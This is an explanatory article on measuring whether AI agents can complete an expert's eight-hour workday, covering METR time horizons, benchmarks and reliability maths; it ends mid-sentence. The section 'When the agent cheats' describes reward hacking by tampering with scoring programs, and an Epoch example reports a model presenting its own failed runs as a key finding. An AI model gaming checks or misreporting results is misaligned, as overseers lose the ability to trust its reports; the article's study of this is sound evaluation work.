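# Can AI systems do an expert's full day of work?

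## What would count as an eight-hour expert-level day?

One way to describe an AI system's ability is to ask whether it could do what a skilled professional does in a working day of about eight hours. No established test is called an "eight-hour expert-level day", and two people who use the phrase can mean quite different things. One may mean a program that runs overnight, and the other a spreadsheet that would take an analyst a full working day.

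These systems are built around a generative model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text, and often images, to produce new text in response to its input. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. On its own, the model can only produce a reply, so engineers run it in a loop to carry out tasks. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running some code, ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the model then selects the next step. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The software around it, which supplies the tools, manages the history of the run and determines when the run ends, is called the harness.

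*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 130 tasks written by professionals in healthcare and finance. Its harness is fairly plain. The agent gets a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, and works in a sealed-off computer environment that holds the files for the job. The run ends when the model sends a reply that contains text and no tool call, or when it reaches 1,000 turns or six hours.

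In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) argued for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) on a scale of time, rather than treating it as a line that a system has or hasn't crossed. He used the name "t-AGI" for a system that can outdo the majority of human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects in a picture. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, developing new apps and reviewing scientific papers. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

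Ngo's main reason for ranking by time was that staying coherent over a long stretch is hard, for people too, and that longer episodes take a language model further from its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data. He set aside how many copies of a system run, and for how long. He doubted that the exact threshold for "expert" would matter much, but he wanted the comparison to be with experts rather than laypeople because most people have hardly any practice at most tasks.

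The definition requires a very broad range of abilities ("most cognitive tasks"), but it doesn't specify how reliable the system must be across attempts, how much the experts know about the particular job beforehand, or whether anyone may help.

### Which eight hours

An AI agent can run for eight hours without doing what an expert would do in eight hours. The best-known measurements in this area come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. Its "time horizon" is the task length at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes.

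How long an AI system works on a task is a poor guide to how long a person would need. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, largely because they take fewer steps, looking up less and often writing a piece of code in one go. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task on a test whose deliverables include financial models and board presentations set in multi-week projects. DAYJOB limits each attempt to six hours, although a professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average for the healthcare tasks and 16.6 for the finance ones.

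Long runs can also end in poor work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days to answer the central questions of unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that each take on part of a job) around the clock for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. This is the company's account of its own experiment, and even if it is accurate, eight days of work by that many subagents doesn't convert into a specific number of human hours.

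It is easy to confuse an AI agent's time limit with the time an expert would need for the same task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has a default time limit of eight hours per task, but later calls these "eight-hour expert tasks". The limit applies only to the agent's running time, and the same work could take an expert two hours, or forty.

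A day's work can also consist of many short jobs, which METR does not count as one long task. It considers solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. It treats hunting for needles in a 10-million-word haystack the same way. Either job could be shared among many people, or many copies of a model, without any of them needing to know what the others had found. METR keeps the word "long" for work that can't easily be split this way. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

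A single eight-hour job requires more sustained coherence than sixteen separate half-hour jobs, because the agent has to act in hour seven on what it learned in hour two, and an early mistake affects later work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tried out AI models on its staff's regular work. One job was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, set the token budget for those models too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then treated the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

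Ngo thought that even projects lasting many years almost always break down into subtasks that don't require the full picture. If that's right, whether work counts as one long task or many short ones depends partly on how well someone has divided it in advance. But dividing the work is a good part of the expert's job. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also points out that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and other people, that the goal can change, and that sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing.

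Even when tasks are measured in human hours, an "eight-hour task" is usually one that somebody who knows the work thinks would take about a day. In the Time Horizon 1.1 version of METR's task suite, 31 of the 228 tasks are listed at eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 figures are estimates. The creators of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks chose each task's length from eight ranges, the lowest being one to two hours and the highest more than forty. The median task falls between five and ten hours, and about a third are put at twenty or more, which raises the average to 13.6.

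### Whose eight hours

How much an expert gets done in eight hours depends partly on how well they know the project. The people METR pays to attempt its tasks are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It also warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of work of a professional who already knows the project.

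Suppose a company's billing system has a fault. The engineer who wrote half of the system would find and fix it in two hours. A contractor would need eight, including six spent reading code. METR's convention uses the contractor's time, so this counts as an eight-hour task. An agent that completes it has done a contractor's full day of work but has saved the company only two hours of its engineer's time.

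One could try to close the gap by giving the agent what the employee knows. Some of that knowledge is in files, but METR's list of what employees draw on also includes earlier conversations and tacit knowledge, the sort of thing nobody has written down. Test designers put this background into a detailed brief or, as with DAYJOB, into a folder of documents that reviewers have checked for completeness. Both methods require someone to turn the employee's knowledge into text before the agent starts, which nobody has done on an ordinary workday.

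METR gives two further reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI's abilities vary greatly between fields. Most jobs also don't consist of well-specified exercises that a computer can score.

### How good is good enough

The lowest standard anyone could reasonably call professional is minimally sufficient work, which does what the request literally asked and is usable, even if a good professional would have done better. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which describes a tax edition of the DAYJOB benchmark, opens with an example. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence requirement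 for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting that requirement around the end of August 2027, a deadline a decent accountant would have told her about.

A stricter standard compares the AI's work with a human's. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, an expert ranks two unlabelled deliverables, one by a model and one by a human professional. Epoch AI describes the result as a win, tie or loss for the model. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of paid freelance projects, uses a similar test. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it counts a project as automated when human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's.

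Whether an AI's work counts as expert-level depends on which human it is compared with and how closely the judge examines the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an appealing picture of the building, but its actual 3D model had flaws that a judge would have found only by opening the 3D file.

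Most employers care whether they can use the work without fixing it. Epoch AI graded models against the standards it sets for its own staff. The best two met 65% of the criteria on average, and Hong and colleagues write that every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. They treat 100% as the score at which Epoch could hand a task over to a model. One task, making a basic chart, did reach that point. Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, usually makes an acceptable one in one try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong (2026) tried newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

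Work that falls short of this bar can still save time, but it doesn't always. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho found that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked all right at first but was off in so many ways that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

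The strictest bar on paper requires the deliverable to meet every criterion in a rubric, a list experts draw up in advance. If a deliverable meets m of a rubric's K criteria, its partial score is m/K, and it earns a strict pass only when m = K. The two measures differ widely in practice. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 has a score of 63.2% and a pass rate of 38.2%. Some tests go further and single out one kind of mistake. On a legal benchmark described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), one made-up citation, or any other factual mistake that matters to the case, reduces the main score for that piece of work to zero.

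A deliverable can meet one standard and fail the next. In one DAYJOB task, for example, a firm wants to send a new client the first reports on its fund and asks whether there is any reason not to send them today. The 13 files include a share price in South African cents that someone has entered as rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. Suppose a memo finds this error, puts the overstatement at $25.7 million, catches the smaller pricing errors and raises no false alarms. It recommends holding the reports until someone confirms whether the price is quoted in cents or rand.

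This memo is at least minimally sufficient, since the reader now knows that the reports are wrong. It is much better than a memo from a hurried colleague who missed the cents altogether. It meets 19 of the 20 criteria, or 95%, but the one it misses determines what should happen next, which is that the reports stay on hold until somebody corrects the position. Confirming the currency doesn't correct it. A manager who followed the memo exactly could confirm the quote, lift the hold and send the client a figure that is $25.7 million too high. Finley and colleagues use this case to show what a memo can get wrong and still meet a 95% threshold.

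These standards can't be ranked simply from easiest to hardest. Rubric writers try to specify in advance what acceptance will require, but a deliverable can fall short of a strict pass over a detail no manager would care about, or meet every criterion and still be sent back because the tone is wrong for the client.

### Sixteen half-hour tasks

How often must the system succeed? Suppose that a day consists of 16 separate half-hour tasks and that an agent gets each of them right 98% of the time. If the failures are independent of each other, the chance that all 16 succeed is 0.98 multiplied by itself 16 times:

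0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

If an agent has a 98% chance of completing each of a day's sixteen tasks correctly, and failures are independent, something goes wrong on more than a quarter of days. At 95% per task, only 44% of days are free of errors. For 95% of days to be free of errors, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.7% per task (the sixteenth root of 0.95). It would then fail about one task in 300, compared with one in 50 at 98%.

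Treating failures as independent is a simplification that affects the estimate for the day. If the agent always completed either all 16 tasks or none, a 98% success rate per task would also mean 98% per day. If failures were spread out so that no day ever had two, the daily rate would be 1 − 16 × 0.02, or 68%. Independence gives about 72%, near the bottom of that range. Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent's chance of completing a day's work would depend a good deal on which tasks the day included.

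The calculation also counts the whole day as a failure if any one task fails. Often that is too strict, since someone can fix a badly filed expense claim the next day, for example. Mistakes within a single eight-hour task are harder to put off. The agent may notice a bad step and repair it, or it may build on it for the rest of the task.

### A working definition

The remaining variable is human help, which can be easy to miss. When Ho forecast the dates by which AI would succeed at his tasks "on its first try", the first try included two rounds of comments from Epoch's staff. DAYJOB allows no such help and instructs the agent to produce its best work without asking for clarification. An agent that needs two rounds of comments may still be well worth using, but writing them takes up part of the expert's day.

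With that in place, a working definition can name all four things. An AI system can do an eight-hour expert-level day in a given field if:

- it completes a coherent piece of work that would take a skilled professional who already knows the job about eight hours (task length);
- the person responsible for the work would use the result without edits (quality bar);
- it manages this on at least 95% of such pieces of work (reliability);
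- nobody helps it between the request and the delivery (human help).

The definition deliberately leaves out how long the agent runs, and finishing in twenty minutes would be even better. A day of separate short tasks can also count, as long as the 95% success rate applies to the day as a whole. The 95% threshold is a choice, and it allows about one bad day in a month of twenty working days, which might be fine for market research but is surely too many for calculating drug doses.

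Many weaker claims are still interesting if it's clear which part is weaker. A 50% time horizon of eight hours, for instance, involves tasks of the same length, but the hours are a newcomer's, the work only has to pass an automatic check, and the agent only has to succeed half the time.

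## How long are the tasks that AI systems can complete?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in April 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about one hour, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about an hour. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, added in May 2026, has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. On a newer set of tasks, which METR introduced in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% time horizon of about a work week. Most of the tasks behind these figures are in software. For a model to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks have to be several times shorter.

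### From a pile of tasks to a time horizon

METR wants to put weak old models and strong new ones on the same scale, so it needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an explainer on the original 2025 study, describes both ends of the range. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each of which takes a person one to 30 seconds. The longest include RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. Many of the tasks in between come from a third collection called HCAST.

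One of the longer tasks is to write code that processes payments. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of the 2025 study, describes how the code has to match pairs of payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any transaction twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the dataset lists an average human time of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

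METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of a single very slow person. If three people finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 4 × 8 × 16, or 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 9 hours and 20 minutes. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time that someone took while checking the task for faults.

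To test a new model as an agent, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. That makes roughly 1,000 runs. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks down.

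METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls, the curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so the agent has an even chance of completing a task of length h. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, doubling the task length always reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to 16.

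If an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and β is 0.8, the curve predicts that it will succeed on about 75% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). This agent would therefore reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 1 hour and 25 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

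### The published values

In January 2026 METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models with Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that recalculation. To calculate the intervals, METR draws many random samples from its tasks and runs and refits the curve to each one.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Interval | March 2026 correction |
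|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | before |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | above the range METR considers reliable | after |

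On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from reacting too strongly to a few data points. Such a mistake matters most for the best models, which fail so few tasks that there is little data to determine the curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours before the correction. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figure as about 12 hours. The other pre-correction values in the table may also be somewhat too high, but a difference of this size is small compared with the intervals.

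At 80% reliability, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours. Both figures are well short of an eight-hour workday.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its old suite of 170 tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring contained errors or agents could cheat too easily. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and it considers the new suite better.

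The testing software made a smaller difference. METR compared its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, on the same tasks. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. These gaps are well within the confidence intervals, but they are a reason not to read much into a half-hour difference between two models.

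### Why the suite stopped measuring the best models

To find the point at which an agent succeeds half the time, a test needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, which left little to put an upper limit on its ability. The model's 12-hour estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Because the interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, Lee couldn't tell whether this sudden acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

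Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A faulty scoring script for one of them can shift the group's measured success rate by 20 percentage points. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. "At least 16 hours" is therefore better read as the limit of what the suite can reliably measure than as an estimate of what the model can do.

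The human times are least reliable in the same part of the range, where most of them are estimates. METR's intervals don't reflect this, because the calculation treats every human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. But that figure assumes that the errors are random and partly cancel out, and an AI wrote nearly all of the code used to calculate it.

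If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28. The times may be too short because METR drops failed human attempts, so a task that most people failed counts as short if one expert finished it quickly. ErnestScribbler finds that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would take at work, because the expert would know more about the job. The trend over time is much less affected, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

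Another worry is that the time a person needs may be the wrong measure of a task's difficulty. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to this measure and calls the graph's premise flawed. One can partly check the measure by looking at whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It uses item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It replaces METR's straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve.

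The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This supports METR's use of task length to measure difficulty in the range that matters for a working day, where longer tasks tend to be harder, but it means that some of the early growth on the chart required little improvement in ability. Above eight hours, both this curve and METR's are based on few tasks.

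### When the agent cheats

Some agents pass a task's automatic check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review anything suspicious and decide whether to change the runs' scores.

It isn't obvious how to score a run in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, cheats to pass the check twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 67% if cheating counts as success, 33% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% if reviewers discard the runs in which it cheated.

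Suppose the agent does the same on all eight-hour tasks, and β is again 0.8. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about 19 hours in the first case, 3.4 hours in the second and 8 hours in the third. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, so the horizons differ only because of the scoring decision.

If the aim is to find out whether an agent can do an expert's day of work, it seems right to count runs in which it cheated as failures, since an employer would get nothing usable from them. But this may understate what the agent is capable of, because it might have solved those tasks if it had tried. Leaving the runs out amounts to assuming that it would have done about as well on them as on the others. A researcher who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may reasonably prefer to leave them out or count them as successes.

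### The update of November 2026

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

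*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours, that is two and a half times the old ceiling. But the figure is rounded and second-hand, and most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates. Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling, but it's still hard to find out how long they take people, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive and some of the experts will fail.

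The update also includes a few tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing AI evaluations for METR's staff. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached METR's grade of "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Even so, no model has produced a usable design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either result is hard to convert into a number of hours, because the time a person spends on such a task counts only if the work is good enough.

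### Outside METR's tasks

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. Its other research is relevant to two of them, the narrow range of fields and the messiness of real work.

In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in other fields were also growing exponentially, but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. If an agent had a horizon of eight hours in software, a horizon 100 times shorter in another field would be about five minutes. A single figure for "AI" would describe neither field well, and a lawyer or an architect can't infer much about their own work from a chart of software tasks.

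METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that their results are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks have to be automatically scorable, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements. None involves working with or against other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He's right that success on a tidy version of a job doesn't show that a system can do the messy one, but his conclusion goes too far, since a system that failed at the tidy version would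 be unlikely to manage the real job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks on their own, using its researchers' real work rather than tasks designed as tests. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This improvement was rapid, but the October rates suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, far below a work week. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve the models.

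Naam estimates that the time horizon on real tasks, at 80% reliability, is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extending METR's trend to newer models gives estimates 41 and 33 times higher, or about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. Even if experts were ten times faster, a gap of three or four times would remain, which could come from messier tasks, stricter standards for success or an extrapolation that runs too high. Ten is an upper estimate, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

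## How reliable would a system have to be to get through a full day?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours fails half of the eight-hour tasks it attempts. To succeed on 95% of them, it would need a longer 50% horizon. How much longer depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and researchers' estimates differ widely.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, which is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a human would need. Success then decays the way a radioactive substance does, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If t is the task length and T50 is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success is:

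P = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole. The risk is the same however finely one divides the task, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks. If this is right, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, since otherwise a failed step wouldn't so often make the whole task fail.

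Ord drew this curve over METR's 2025 results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord's curve implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

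Other results fit less well. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts that they would be about three times shorter. The results for people who attempted METR's tasks don't fit the curve either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their early mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human results combine strong and weak performers, which would make the curve fall more slowly even if each person failed at a constant rate.

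Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every AI model in the data was a falling rate. Ord concluded that the constant rate had overestimated agents' success on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and underestimated it on longer ones. This was bad news for anyone who wants high reliability, because the short tasks are the ones that matter for that.

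### The horizon that a full day needs

METR's logistic curve also falls more slowly than Ord's first curve on long tasks. If we write T50 for h and k for β, the formula given earlier becomes P = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^k).

METR's time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview are 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, which give a logistic curve with a slope k of about 0.84. To complete an eight-hour task with probability P, an agent needs a 50% horizon (T50) of 8 × ln 2 / (−ln P) hours if its failure rate is constant, or 8 × (P/(1−P))^(1/k) hours if its success rate follows the logistic curve.

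| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed, constant failure rate | 50% horizon needed, logistic curve with k ≈ 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 h | 8 h |
| 80% | about 25 h | about 41 h |
| 95% | about 108 h | about 260 h |
| 99% | about 552 h | about 1,840 h |

To complete a full day's work 95% of the time, an agent would need an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly three 40-hour weeks if its failure rate is constant, or six and a half weeks if its success rate follows a logistic curve. To reach 99% under the logistic curve, it would need an even chance at a task that takes a person most of a working year.

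These numbers are illustrative, because 16 hours is only a lower bound on the model's 50% horizon. If the true figure were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, k would be about 0.68, and the horizon needed for 95% reliability would rise from 260 hours to about 620. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and Naam's 80% horizon of four hours, k would be 1 and the requirement would be about 150 hours. The slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies an average k of about 0.87, which gives a requirement of about 240 hours.

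The 99% row is the least trustworthy. METR warns that results at such high success rates would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring script that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent scores 99%. The 99% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of the logistic curve's value, and that it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right. With the Weibull shape he considers typical of AI agents (about 0.6), a system would need a 50% horizon of about 610 hours to have a 95% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and more than 9,000 hours for a 99% chance.

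### Do agents become less likely to fail as they go on?

Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon spends its day on either one eight-hour task or sixteen separate half-hour tasks. Under a constant failure rate, it has a 71% chance of getting through the day in both cases. Under the logistic curve with k at 0.84, it has a 64% chance of completing the single task. It succeeds on about 95% of half-hour tasks, so if failures are independent, it has only a 43% chance of completing all sixteen.

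It's strange that one long task would be safer than the short ones. Maybe an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the job and is less likely to fail in the second. But the same pattern can appear even if no agent behaves this way, because some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on hard tasks and 32 hours on easy ones, and that half of the tasks of every length are hard. It succeeds on 73% of two-hour tasks overall. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, its success rate at eight hours would be 0.73 to the fourth power, or 28%. It is actually 45%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the failure rate falls during a task, although it is constant for each kind of task.

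Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Even a failure rate that rises during each task could produce METR's logistic curve, given the right mixture of difficulties. Running the agent on the same task more than once helps. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at an eight-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one attempt at an equally tricky 16-hour task. The chance that both shorter attempts succeed should therefore equal the chance that the longer one does.

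For the strongest models in METR's data, Zhao finds that requiring two attempts to both succeed, instead of one, typically shortens the tasks a model can do at a given success rate by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, rather than 2. This is evidence against a falling failure rate. It could mean that the agents' mistakes compound, or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

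The evidence is fairly fragile. In METR's older task suite, the finding holds for all five of the strongest models when Zhao compares runs that METR started at different times, which reduces the risk that a shared technical fault made the runs fail together. In the newer suite, it holds for nine of ten models in the main analysis but for none when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. AI assistants also did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao checked the proofs. To settle the question, someone would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Until then, there is little reason to assume that an agent that has got through the morning is less likely to fail in the afternoon.

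### A much flatter curve

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), of the research group MIT FutureTech, found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that task length hardly matters. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to turn each one into concrete assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information.

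The researchers then had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the assignments in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months of experience in the occupation rated five answers to each assignment and estimated how long the work would take a person. They were not told that AI had written the answers. The July 2026 revision of the study covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 assignments and 60,845 ratings.

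The raters imagined how a manager would see each answer and scored it from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer needed substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 meant it needed edits. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Of all the answers, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

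Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the ratings. It predicts the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of P/(1−P). With a pass mark of 7 and t in minutes, the result is:

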